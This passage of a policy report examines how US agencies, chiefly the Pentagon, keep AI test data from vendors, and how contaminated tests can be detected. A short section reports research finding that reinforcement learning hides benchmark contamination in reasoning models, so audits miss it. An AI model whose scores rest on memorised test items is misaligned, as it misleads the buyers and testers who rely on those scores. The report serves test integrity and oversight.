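The Pentagon does not appear to have changed any of this by mid-2026. *DoD Issuances*, the Department of Defense's official list of manuals, showed no change to the AI manual in October 2025. Washington Headquarters Services, which publishes Pentagon directives, listed a new manual on cyber testing in February 2026 but no new version of the AI manual between January and early May. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's buyers, includes a 2025 guidebook on developmental testing of AI. As of June 2026, the log had nothing newer on operational testing than the December 2024 instruction that the AI manual implements.

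The Pentagon had detailed rules for testing software that labels photographs, but no equivalent rules for the language models it was giving to its three million staff.

### The White House memorandum

The government's general rules for buying AI are in memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, which Vought (2025) sent to federal agencies as director of the White House budget office. It covers contracts that result from requests for proposals issued on or after 30 September 2025, and older contracts that an agency renews after that date.

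When an agency compares proposals, it must test the products "to the greatest extent practicable". The contract must then let the agency monitor and evaluate the system regularly, for example every three or six months. When an agency evaluates a system independently, it must use data it has defined itself, which prevents a vendor from choosing an easy test.

The memorandum is less strict about secrecy. The data "should not be accessible to the vendor", and it should be as similar as possible to the data the system will process in use. Since the same passage uses "must" for other duties, "should" is presumably a recommendation. Vought does not explain the choice, but a strict ban would have been hard to apply to chatbots that run on the vendor's servers, because every test question passes through those servers.

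Vendors must give the agency enough access and time to complete its evaluation. The agency may instead let the vendor run the tests "when most appropriate". The agency must then monitor the vendor closely and ask for results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce them, if practicable.

Reproducing a result is useful but does not make the test independent. If a vendor has trained its software on the test photographs and scores 95%, an agency that repeats the test on the same photographs will also get 95%. The scientists who reviewed TRW's missile-defence software could likewise confirm the company's calculations but not the data behind them.

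### What the vendor may train on

The memorandum separately requires contracts to permanently prohibit vendors from using non-public agency data, or the system's outputs, to further train "publicly or commercially available AI algorithms" without the agency's explicit consent.

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs gives a company 50,000 old benefit claims. The company may not use them to train the next version of a chatbot it sells to everyone, unless the department agrees. But the rule does not stop the company from using them to train a private model for the department alone. Agencies usually supply data for that purpose, so the rule does little to keep training and test data apart in the purchases where they are most likely to overlap.

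The provision gives better protection to an agency that tests a commercial chatbot. The questions staff type are agency data and the answers are outputs, so the company cannot train its next commercial model on either. The provision doesn't necessarily prevent engineers from reading the questions and using them to choose between two versions of the model. Another provision partly covers that case by allowing vendors to collect and keep agency data only when the contract's purposes reasonably require it.

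The exception for consent is sensible because an agency may want a commercial product to improve at government work. But the memorandum does not name the official who gives consent or require that person to check whether the data includes test items. A program office that wants a better product could agree to hand over a whole archive without consulting the people who will later test the product.

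### Purchases that neither document covers

The memorandum's requirements do not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI that is part of a national security system. Federal law defines these systems broadly, to include those used for intelligence, for commanding forces, in weapons, or for classified work. The memorandum also has smaller exemptions for basic research, for AI that a contractor happens to use in its own work, and for common commercial products with some AI built in, such as word processors.

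The exemptions leave a gap when combined with the manual's exclusion of generative AI.

| Purchase | Pentagon manual | White House memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Software that finds trucks in military drone video | Applies: testers must withhold data | Does not apply: national security system |
| Chatbot for classified military planning | Does not apply: generative AI | Does not apply: national security system |
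| Chatbot for routine Pentagon paperwork | Does not apply: generative AI | Applies: the vendor should not see test data |
| Software that analyses veterans' benefit claims | Does not apply: civilian agency | Applies: the vendor should not see test data |

The chatbot for classified planning is the worst case, because outsiders are least able to run their own tests on that kind of system. If it belonged to a major weapons program, other rules would require the testing office's director to approve its operational test. A program office can always choose to withhold test data or write the requirement into a contract, but neither document obliges it to.

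### What agencies did in practice

In April 2026, GAO published a review of 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use. The review covered 44 contracts and other agreements awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, before the White House memorandum, so it can show what problems agencies had but not whether the memorandum solved them. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety, so they don't represent government purchases as a whole.

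Officials at all four agencies, and at the Department of Commerce, had trouble working out how to test AI before and after awarding a contract. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is part of Commerce, said no well-defined universal tests exist because AI services vary so much. Veterans Affairs officials buying software to help with benefit claims also struggled to decide how to compare vendors' proposals because they had too few technical experts.

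Some agencies had found practical ways to test AI products. The Maven program gave small contracts to several vendors to test their products before committing to a larger purchase. GSA runs the USAi platform, which offers chatbots from several companies to the whole government. Its staff repeatedly ran a set of tests on the leading models, partly to find out whether new versions justify their often much higher prices. These tests belong to the buyer, which is an advantage. GAO does not report whether any vendor in the 13 purchases could see the test items beforehand, so the review does not show how often agencies kept an independent test set.

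FEMA's damage-assessment software, which examined aerial images after disasters, shows why that matters. Officials found that it had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to be less accurate in regions that looked different from those in its training images. With a withheld set of images from such regions, FEMA could have measured the problem before a hurricane struck. The officials told the vendor what they had found but did not write it down for other FEMA staff who might use the same contract. FEMA renewed the arrangement for another year but had retired the software by February 2026.

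FEMA's other purchase in the review was the disaster-planning software. An existing contract prevented officials from requiring post-award tests meant to improve the planning features. FEMA has since retired that system too, and GAO does not say why.

The officials made this choice to meet a deadline, but it meant that the terms of a general contract, negotiated by others for other purposes, determined how much FEMA could test. This is hard to correct later because a vendor does not have to accept new duties under an existing contract.

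The Pentagon has a mixed record of following its own AI policies. GAO published another review in October 2026, and officials said that AI weapons and projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The office responsible for those guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The guidelines are much broader than the rule on withheld data, so this is only indirect evidence about test sets. But short-staffed offices probably have more trouble following a rule that takes expertise and time, and the Pentagon's testing office has also lost most of its people.

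### A standard clause for AI contracts

GSA has since drafted a standard AI clause, which could prevent some problems like FEMA's. Robles (2026), in *GSA’s draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*, reported on a revised draft in July aimed at purchases of large language models. Companies had until 3 August to comment. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others objected to several parts of the draft, including its principles on "unbiased AI", and to the possibility that it would exclude open-source AI.

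Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that GSA issued the clause at the end of September with some of the changes that industry had asked for, and that it took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause isn't yet a permanent regulation, because GSA adopted it as a "deviation", which lets an agency depart from existing regulations before formally changing them. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes it as a policy for new contracts, so it does not automatically change existing ones.

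The clause's most useful feature for testing is how it handles model updates. It combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer, as the technology blogger Zava (2026) explains in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. With notice alone, an agency would know when its current model will disappear, but not whether the replacement can do the same work.

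FEMA bought its planning software through GSA's catalogue of negotiated contracts. An agency in the same hurry today might already have a right to test under its contract, if GSA includes the clause there. That right would not keep the test items secret, so the agency would still have to write questions the vendor hadn't seen and decide whether it could safely reuse them for the next model.

### Could the Pentagon waive its own rule?

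In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026). It creates a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly under the official in charge of research and engineering. The board can waive any requirement not set by statute.

The strategy calls for eliminating "blockers" to data sharing, test and evaluation, contracting and several other areas. The sentence ends by referring to "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that test requirements are themselves among the obstacles, though read literally it could mean removing obstacles to testing so that tests happen sooner. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth said that the department now treated barriers in these areas as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic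 inconveniences".

The duty to withhold test data is in a manual and not in any statute, so the board could probably waive it. The Pentagon could also rewrite the manual without asking Congress. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sets out how the department drafts, approves and publishes such documents. A waiver would be quicker, and it would be harder for outsiders to notice because the strategy does not require the board to publish its decisions.

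Major weapons programs have some protection, because the board cannot waive the legal requirement for the testing office's director to approve their test plans. If the board excused a program from withholding data, the director could still refuse to approve a plan that had no independent test set. The manual also leaves decisions about exceptions to the director, at least for programs on the testing office's oversight list. The strategy does not specify what happens if the board and the director disagree. In practice, the director would have to oppose a board that the Secretary had created, and would have far fewer staff than the office had a year earlier. Most AI purchases are not major weapons programs, so this protection would not apply to them.

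As a Pentagon committee, the board presumably cannot excuse the department from a memorandum that the White House issued to every agency, although the strategy does not limit the board to the Pentagon's own rules. This matters little for weapons and classified systems, which the memorandum already exempts.

There is no public evidence that the board has waived a rule on test data, but another part of the strategy could weaken the rule without a waiver. The Pentagon's AI office can order the release of any departmental data to "cleared users with valid purpose", subject to security guidelines, and anyone who refuses a request must justify the refusal within seven days. The strategy makes no exception for test data. A company engineer with a security clearance might count as such a user, and improving a model sounds like a valid purpose. The testers would have a good reason to refuse, but they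 would have to know about the request and give their reason within the seven days.

### The argument for speed

The strategy justifies all this by arguing that military AI is a race. It accepts that systems will have faults and says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Commercial models improve so quickly that the Pentagon wants new ones in use within 30 days of public release, which leaves little time for a long test. Emil Michael, the official who oversees the board, said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* that "speed defines victory in the AI era".

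The strategy also proposes that the Pentagon find faults by giving systems to troops early, collecting their comments within days, and updating the software continually. Experience in the field has an advantage over a badly kept test set because it provides fresh evidence in realistic conditions, and the vendor cannot have trained on next week's drone video.

However, troops can notice some errors much more easily than others. An analyst who receives an alert can look at the picture and see that the "truck" is a barn. If the software misses a truck, the analyst gets no alert and may never learn of the mistake. To count missed trucks, somebody has to search a sample of video carefully without relying on the software, which amounts to building an independent test set. The strategy would base most future funding decisions on how much people use a system and how it affects missions, but heavy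 use does not show how many trucks the system misses.

A waiver could sometimes be reasonable. If an enemy introduces a new vehicle and the army has only 20 photographs of it, commanders may want all 20 in the training set by tomorrow. They would then know that nobody had tested the software on that vehicle. A waiver for a whole program would be harder to justify, because the army can withhold data it already has without delaying anything.

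### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It applies across British defence, whereas many civilian AI rules broadly exempt the military. It covers data quality and testing, but much of it concerns who is responsible for an AI system and how they manage its risks. It is ministry policy rather than an act of Parliament, so the ministry can change it much as the Pentagon can change its manual.

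The European Union's AI Act lets the vendor hold both the training data and the test data, although the two must be separate. For systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as software that helps decide who receives public benefits, training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people and places where the system will operate. The Act defines test data as data for "an independent evaluation" of the system. But these duties fall on the provider, usually the company that builds the system, and for most high-risk systems the provider also carries out the assessment before sale. Regulators can demand to see all the data, so they can look for overlap afterwards.

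The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army that bought the truck software would have to write its own rules about what to withhold from the vendor. However, a company that sold a version of the software for civilian policing could have to meet the Act's requirements for that version.

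## How does test material reach a vendor when nobody hands it over?

Most of the rules on test data cover what a buyer may give the vendor. But test items can also reach a vendor through ordinary work, such as a trial of the product or a request to fix a fault. Contract terms and technical measures can block some of these routes but only limit others, so a buyer also needs ways to find out afterwards whether a system was exposed to the test items before.

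### Near-copies from the same flight

The army can group its photographs by flight, place and period, and give each whole group to either the vendor or the tester. This keeps near-copies of the vendor's training photographs out of the test. If the same trucks stood in a yard all week, the photographs from every flight over the yard that week belong in one group.

This makes the test fairer but less precise. Suppose the tester gets eight flights with 50 photographs each, and the software scores 90%. Photographs from one flight tend to be easy or hard together. If the correlation between results from the same flight is 0.1, the standard correction divides 400 by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 400 photographs give as much information as about 68 independent ones. The margin of error is then about 7 percentage points, compared with about 3 if all 400 were independent.

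The grouping also covers only the army's own photographs. The vendor may have bought satellite images of the same yard, or trained on another agency's video of it. The contract can require the vendor to record the sensor, place and time of every image it trains on, so the tester can look for matches, but the vendor may have no such records for images it collected years earlier.

### Test questions on the vendor's servers

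When an agency tests a chatbot on the vendor's servers, the vendor may log the questions to bill the agency, fix faults or detect abuse. If an engineer reads the log, or someone adds it to a training set, the test has leaked.

The White House memorandum on buying AI restricts training on such logs, but its wording covers only publicly or commercially available models. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) describes the ban more broadly, as covering training for any purpose outside the specific contract. An agency that wants the broader ban should write it into the contract.

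GSA's standard AI clause may also help. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a revised draft defined "Government Data" as everything the government submits to a language model and everything the model generates under the contract. That would include test questions and answers. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the March 2026 draft would also have overridden the vendor's terms of service. Those terms often determine how long a company keeps its logs. An agency needs to check its contract, since the wording may differ from these drafts. The law firm PilieroMazza notes that the revised draft applied only to GSA contracts in which a language model processes government data, so it would not have covered the truck software.

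A ban on training doesn't stop people from reading the questions. A good retention term therefore states which vendor staff may read the questions, answers and logs, and when the vendor must delete them, including any backups. The strictest version, zero retention, requires the servers to keep nothing after they answer.

A vendor can learn something about a test from the pattern of use. IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* points out that a company can learn about an agency's weaknesses without training on its data, for example from how often users abandon a task. If a vendor notices 400 questions about Arctic fuel supplies in the week before an acceptance decision, its engineers know what to work on. The agency can hide the timing by mixing test questions with ordinary use over several weeks, but the vendor can still see the subject.

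Running the model on government computers avoids most of these problems, but the vendor's maintenance engineers may still see the logs, and automatic crash reports can send pieces of text back to the company unless the agency blocks them. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it, its developer needs no access. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, said the duties that GSA's draft would pass down to developers of open-weight models are unworkable. Those duties matter little for test secrecy when the agency hosts the model itself, because the developer never receives the questions, although the contractor that installs and runs the model might.

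Sometimes the vendor will not let its model leave its servers and the agency cannot let its test questions leave the agency's servers. In March 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), agreed to study this problem with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing across organisations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes research on evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark stays confidential. The agreement does not yet provide a service that agencies can use.

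An agency cannot inspect every server a company owns, so it has to trust the company's statement that it has deleted the test questions. A written certificate at least makes a false statement risky for the company. National Law Review lists misrepresenting the origin of training data as one thing that can expose a contractor to a False Claims Act case, the kind of lawsuit that Schwartz brought against TRW.

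### Pilots and repairs

In a pilot, real users try the product on real work. Suppose analysts use the truck software for three months and correct its answers on 4,000 photographs. The vendor trains on the corrections, as its contract allows. Later the tester wants realistic photographs with reliable labels and picks 500 from the pilot, so the vendor has already seen the whole test.

To keep pilot material out of the test, the tester can use photographs taken after the pilot or from units that did not take part. The pilot agreement should give the agency a full copy of the logs, so the tester knows what to avoid, and set a date by which the vendor must delete its copy. The vendor's engineers will still remember what went wrong. That does no harm if the same faults occur in ordinary work, because fixing them improves the product. But if the tester simply repeats the pilot, the score will be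 misleading.

Repairs can cause the same overlap once the system is in use. When the software misses a truck, the army sends the photograph to the vendor, which needs it to fix the fault. The Pentagon's manual says the independent test set should grow over time, and that photograph is an obvious addition. If the tester adds it, it will be in both the training set and the test set.

The army could instead divide each batch of failures at random. Suppose the software has missed trucks in 60 snowy photographs, and the army sends 40 to the vendor and keeps 20. If the repaired software finds the trucks in 38 of the 40 but only 9 of the 20, it has probably learned those 40 photographs rather than how to find trucks in snow. The army can still use the 40 to check that later updates do not bring back the fault, as long as nobody counts them in the acceptance score. If missed trucks endanger troops,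 commanders may want the vendor to have all 60, and the army would then need new photographs to test the repair.

### Public and leaked documents

Language models first learn from a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, in a stage called pretraining. If the agency bases its questions on a public manual, it wants a model that knows the manual, so it is fine for the model to have read it. But the test becomes misleading if the model has also read the questions and answers, perhaps in an old exam paper or the appendix to a published evaluation.

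The agency can search the web for each question before using it and write new questions from unpublished documents. A leak is still possible even with both precautions, because copies may circulate on sites the agency has not checked.

Asking the vendor to exclude a leaked document creates another problem, because the agency has to tell the vendor what to look for. The agency can avoid revealing the text by sending a hash, a short code computed from the file. But changing one comma produces a different hash, so a hash finds only exact copies.

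### What the solicitation reveals

An agency invites bids by publishing a solicitation. Federal law requires the solicitation to state the main factors the agency will use to judge bids and how important they are, so that companies can compete fairly. The agency does not have to publish the test items. For example, it can say that it will measure how many trucks the software finds in rain, snow and darkness without naming the places or dates.

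Bidders can learn more about the test from sample items. Ten sample photographs, for example, show which camera was used, how high the drone flew and what the usual background is. The tester should leave those samples, and everything else from the same flights, out of the test.

Bidders will still tune their software to the published conditions, which is partly why the agency publishes them. If the army expects to fight in snow, it should want vendors to improve how their software performs in snow. The danger is that the list leaves out conditions that troops will meet, as the laboratory test for truck engines left out long stretches of motorway driving.

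### People who work for both sides

Agencies often hire a company to label their test photographs, and the same company may label training data for the vendor. A consultant who designs the test may also advise a bidder, and an engineer may leave the testing team to work for the vendor.

Some of these ties form after the work begins. In February 2024 Scale AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, announced that the Pentagon's AI office had chosen it to develop ways of testing language models. In June 2025 Meta, which makes such models, bought 49% of the company. There is no evidence that any test material reached Meta, but a check for such ties in February 2024 could not have found Meta's stake.

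The main American rules on these conflicts are in *Subpart 9.5* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which covers most federal purchases. The subpart is meant to keep contractors from holding conflicting roles that might bias their judgement, and from gaining unfair advantages in competing for contracts.

| Subject | Rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering direction | A company that directs a system's engineering without overall responsibility for building it may not supply the system or its major parts | It covers only companies that do substantially all of a list of tasks, which includes setting test requirements and evaluating test data |
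| Evaluating bids | A company may not evaluate its own or a competitor's bid without proper safeguards | It does not clearly cover tests after the award |
| Describing the work | A company that helps write the work statement for a competition usually may not supply what the agency buys | It exempts companies that took part in designing and developing the system |
| Other companies' secrets | A company that advises the government must protect secrets it learns from other companies | It does not protect the government's own test items |

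None of these rules mentions data labelling, and a company that only labels photographs may fall outside all of them. The official in charge of the contract still has a general duty to look for conflicts and deal with them before the award, but an agency head can waive the rules in writing.

The rules also protect fair competition better than they protect the accuracy of a test. If one bidder has seen the test photographs, its rivals can complain of an unfair advantage. But if every bidder has seen them, the test is useless even though nobody has an unfair advantage.

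A law of December 2022 required the government to update the rules. In January 2025 the Pentagon, GSA and NASA proposed a new version in *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (Federal Register, 2025). Bidders would have had to declare whether they had seen government information that could give them an unfair advantage. If they had used a firewall to separate staff who had seen the information from staff preparing the bid, they would have had to confirm that it had held. Contractors whose work raised such risks would also have had to report conflicts that arose after the award, which might have helped in a case like Scale AI's. But the proposal exempted purchases of commercial products, and its duties would not have applied to subcontractors selling commercial products or services. Those exemptions could cover many AI systems and much labelling work.

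The government has not yet adopted that version. In a memo on the wider overhaul of purchasing rules, the Department of Commerce (2025) explained that the new chapter on improper business practices did not include it and that later policy would cover the subject. The chapter that contains subpart 9.5 is also changing. Since 17 February 2026, the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9* has required Pentagon contracting staff to use a revised chapter instead of the codified one. The government formally proposed a rewrite in September, with comments due by 19 October and no date for a final rule, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (Wiley, 2026).

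In the meantime, an agency can use its labelling contract to forbid the company from doing similar work for any bidder for a fixed period, and to require it to report a change of ownership. The agency can also divide the photographs among several companies and mix in some that are not part of the test, so that no company knows the whole test.

It is harder to control what people remember. Before a contract is awarded, federal law forbids officials and advisers from revealing plans for evaluating bids. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposed RFO Rule Would Create Procurement Integrity Specific Process* covers a June 2026 proposal on the related regulations. The ban ends with the award, but the agency may use the same test for years afterwards, so testers should also sign confidentiality agreements. An engineer who moves to the vendor and honours such an agreement will still know which conditions the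 test emphasises, so the buyer may need to change them.

### Searching the training data

The most direct way to check for contamination is to search the vendor's training data for test items. Comparing hashes finds exact copies quickly. Perceptual hashes, which change only slightly when someone crops or brightens a picture, can find near-copies of photographs. For text, a search can look for long runs of shared words, but this often misses paraphrases, as *LastingBench* (2025) and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) both report.

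The best time to search training data for test material is before training begins. When OpenAI prepared GPT-3 in 2020, a bug left some benchmark text in the training data, and the company decided that retraining the model would cost too much. If it had found the bug before training, it could have deleted the text.

The Pentagon's manual requires program managers to give testers access to the training data for the systems it covers. Makers of large language models usually keep their training data secret. The buyer could ask the vendor to search that data for test items, but it would have to reveal the items or provide hashes, which find only exact copies. A third party trusted by both sides could search for near-copies without showing either side's data to the other. Without such an arrangement, the buyer can only look for clues in how the system behaves.

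### Clues in the system's answers

One way to detect leaked test material is to put a marker string, a long random code, in every test file. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on a file that contained it, because the chance of guessing a long code is tiny. Failure to complete the code is much weaker evidence that the test is clean, because the model may have trained on the file without memorising the code, or someone may have copied the questions without it.

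With photographs, the army could deliberately mislabel a few in the test set, say 20, and leave them out of the real score. Software that is right 84% of the time on new photographs should agree with about three of the wrong labels. If its mistakes are independent, it has less than a one in 2,000 chance of agreeing with ten or more, so that result would strongly suggest that the software was trained on the test labels. This method cannot detect a leak of the photographs without their labels.

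The tester can also compare scores on old and new items. If the software scores 88.5% on the 2,000 old photographs and 84% on 500 new ones, the 4.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so it is probably not due to chance. With only 100 new photographs, the margin would be about 7 points. Even a clear gap does not prove a leak, because the new photographs may be harder, as Recht and colleagues found with ImageNet. The best comparison is with photographs that the tester set aside at random from the original collection and never used, since they should be about as hard as the old ones.

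If the tester knows when the vendor stopped collecting training data, they can compare the model's scores on items published before and after that date. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that records when each problem appeared, found that a DeepSeek coding model scored much lower on LeetCode problems published from September 2023 onwards. This method takes little work if the items already have reliable dates. But newer items may differ in other ways, and the vendor may have fine-tuned the model on material published after the date it gives.

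### Statistical tests for what a model has seen

A language model usually finds text from its training data a little more predictable than new text. The difference is too small to show much about one item, so most statistical tests combine many. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, examined three methods:

- LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect items with similar items that the model has definitely never seen.
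- Post-Hoc Dataset Inference does the same with artificial items written by another model, for cases where no unseen items are available.
- CoDeC shows the model one item from a set before testing it on another. The example normally helps, but it may help less or even do harm if the model already knows the set. The method reports contamination if the model's confidence falls on more than 80% of items.

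In one experiment, the researchers used the Pythia models, whose training data is public, so they knew which text the models had been trained on. They gave each method samples of 2,000 documents from four collections, including both training text and text the developers had held back.

| Method | Correctly detected text seen in training | Correctly cleared unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
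| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 0 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

CoDeC found every case of contamination only because it reported contamination every time. Across all the experiments, which also included medical and Polish-language models, the methods were right in 201 of 335 cases (60%). LLM Dataset Inference gave false alarms when the two sets of items differed in style or subject, because it counted that difference as evidence of training.

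A government that writes its own test can avoid this problem by keeping a random part of it as the unseen set. In the study's setup, this would take more than 1,000 items. The tester would also need the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which many commercial services do not reveal. The usual threshold, a *p*-value below 0.1, would flag one clean model in ten even if everything else worked. A positive result is a good reason to question the vendor but not enough to cancel a contract.

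The order of the questions can provide further evidence that the model has seen the test file. If the agency put them in random order and the model has never seen the file, the original order should be no more predictable to the model than any other. It would then have a one in 100 chance of being more predictable than all of 99 random reorderings. This test also requires the model's probabilities, and it fails if the vendor shuffled the questions before training.

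Detection is harder still with reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that if a model trained on benchmark answers while developers were turning it into a reasoning model, later reinforcement learning hid the evidence. When the researchers trained advanced reasoning models on benchmark questions with worked solutions, existing tests found almost no trace. Many of these tests look for memorised text, but a reasoning model may have learned how to reach the answers. Many leading models are now reasoning models, so a test that finds no contamination should give a buyer little reassurance.

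If the vendor keeps its training data secret, a buyer can sometimes show that a leak happened but can never rule one out. Zarzecki and colleagues concluded that open records of where training data came from are still the most reliable basis for claiming that a test has not leaked. Even a thorough check applies only to the model version the tester examined. *EvalSafetyGap* notes that detection methods cannot certify that a model will stay free of test material, so the buyer has to check again when the vendor updates it.

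## How can a buyer build and guard a test set the vendor has not seen?

Checks made after a leak often miss it, so a buyer does better to keep the test data away from the vendor from the start. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Reserve the test data before releasing anything to the vendor.
2. Divide the data by place, time and sensor, not at random.
3. Search the two parts for near-copies.
4. Give the test data to a trusted agent outside the program office.
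5. Run the vendor's software in a closed facility.
6. Limit how often the vendor can try and how much it learns from each attempt.
7. Retire test items that the vendor has learned too much about, and replace them.

Most of these steps need the vendor's agreement, so the buyer has to plan them before it signs the contract. Several American and British programs already use the fifth step, called sequestered testing.

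### Reserving the data first

The safest time to divide a collection is when the data arrive, before anyone can send the vendor test items by mistake.

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), an American collection of scans for AI research, publishes about 80% of its data and holds back the other 20% for testing. *Sequestration of imaging studies in MIDRC* (Baughan, Whitney and colleagues, 2023) describes how it splits each new batch. If a patient is already in the collection, MIDRC puts their new images in the same part as their old ones. It sorts the remaining patients into groups that match on hospital, type of scan, COVID-19 status, race, age, sex and ethnicity, then divides each group at random so that both parts have a similar mix of patients.

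The method works poorly for rare groups. In a trial on 5,000 patients, six characteristics produced 9,072 possible combinations, more than the number of patients. For the 17 patients recorded as American Indian or Alaska Native, the method did no better than a simple random draw. An army with a few dozen sites should therefore match on only one or two characteristics, such as terrain.

Published statistics can also reveal information about a test set. In May 2020 Britain's National Health Service (NHS) began building the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database, partly so that developers could train software to recognise the disease. It held back hidden test data, which it called a "validation set", to assess products before buying them. In *An overview of the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database*, Cushnan, Bennett and colleagues (2021) published detailed statistics on the training data,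 which then comprised 24,465 imaging studies from 7,685 patients. They deliberately excluded the hidden data from their analysis.

### Dividing by place, time and sensor

MIDRC and the NHS database both keep each patient's data in either the training set or the test set, but they do not do the same for hospitals. Software may therefore train on images from the same scanners that produced the test images. Its score measures how well it handles new patients at familiar hospitals, which is enough for a buyer that will use it only there. An army that expects to operate in new places has to keep all data from some places out of the training set and use it for testing.

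*Artificial intelligence for the detection of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest CT* shows that holding out one city's COVID-19 patients from training can reveal a weakness that does not show up in overall accuracy. The researchers retrained two models without any of the COVID-19 patients from Tokyo. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but of the 109 Tokyo patients with the disease, one model detected 87 and the other only 74.

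How much a model's performance drops at a new site depends on how different that site is from the training sites. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* tested ten models trained on the NHS database. They did only slightly worse at an NHS hospital trust that was not in their training data, but performed poorly on images from other countries. A buyer should therefore withhold data from sites that differ from the training sites about as much as the places where the model will be used.

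The age of the test data matters for a similar reason. *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs* followed up a model that had scored 0.76 on its original test. The score is the chance that the model ranks a random infected patient above a random uninfected one, so a coin flip would get 0.5. On a larger and more recent set of X-rays, the model scored 0.67. The researchers also looked at patients' vaccination, age and severity of illness as possible causes, and suggested that the model may not generalise well. Whatever the cause, the older test overstated how well the model would do on recent patients.

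The buyer should also hold out data by sensor. If the army plans to replace its drone cameras next year, it can keep every photograph from one type of camera out of the training data, then use those photographs to test how well the truck software works with an unfamiliar camera.

If the test photographs combine new sites, a later period and a different camera, the tester can't tell which change caused a low score. Scoring separate groups of photographs that each isolate one change solves this. Suppose the software is right on 93% of new photographs from familiar sites, 91% of photographs taken at those sites six months later, and 84% of photographs from sites it has never seen. The vendor then needs photographs from more varied sites much more than it needs newer ones.

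### Why 12,000 photographs may be worth only 158

Suppose the army has collected 60,000 photographs from 40 sites, 1,500 from each. It withholds all 12,000 photographs from eight sites and gives the vendor the other 48,000. If the 12,000 were independent, a score of 90% on them would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point.

They are not independent, because photographs from one site share the same ground, buildings and often the same trucks. As with photographs from one flight, the tester has to divide their number by a correction, which statisticians call the design effect:

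design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of photographs per site and ρ is the within-site correlation. If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 1,499 × 0.05, or about 76. The 12,000 photographs then give about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the margin of error is about 4.7 points.

Even a correlation of 0.05 implies large differences between sites. If average accuracy is 90%, the standard deviation between sites is √(0.05 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 6.7 percentage points. The software might be right 96% of the time at one site and 83% at another. With 1,500 photographs, the tester can measure each site's accuracy very precisely, but still has only eight sites from which to estimate the software's accuracy elsewhere.

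The table shows what the army gains from more photographs and from more sites, again with ρ at 0.05 and a score of 90%.

| Sites in the test | Photographs per site | Total photographs | Equivalent independent photographs | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 800 | 134 | 5.1 |
| 8 | 1,500 | 12,000 | 158 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 269 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 750 | 12,000 | 312 | 3.3 |
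| 24 | 500 | 12,000 | 462 | 2.7 |

Labelling fifteen times as many photographs at the same eight sites narrows the margin of error by less than half a percentage point. Doubling the number of sites narrows it by more than a point, even with only 100 photographs from each. No number of photographs from eight sites can give more precision than 8/0.05 = 160 independent ones. If the army has money for more test data, it should photograph new sites.

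Withholding more sites leaves the vendor with less training data, which may make the software less accurate. The tester may need only 100 of a site's 1,500 photographs, but the vendor must not receive any of them, or the site will no longer be new to the software. The army can keep the spare photographs for later tests.

If the army instead took 300 photographs from each of the 40 sites, the test would measure how well the software works at sites it was trained on, because the vendor would have the other 1,200 photographs from every site. The army needs to know how well it works at new sites. The larger test would give a more precise result, but only for the familiar sites. By the same formula, its 12,000 photographs would be equivalent to about 750 independent ones, with a margin of only 2.1 points.

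The army will not know ρ in advance and must estimate it from how much the scores differ between sites. With only eight sites that estimate is rough, and the usual correction for this widens the margin from 4.7 points to about 5.6. The formula also assumes that the eight sites are a random sample of the places where the army will use the software, so it cannot correct for a program office that picks easy ones. The tester can reduce that risk by grouping the sites by terrain and choosing at random within each group.

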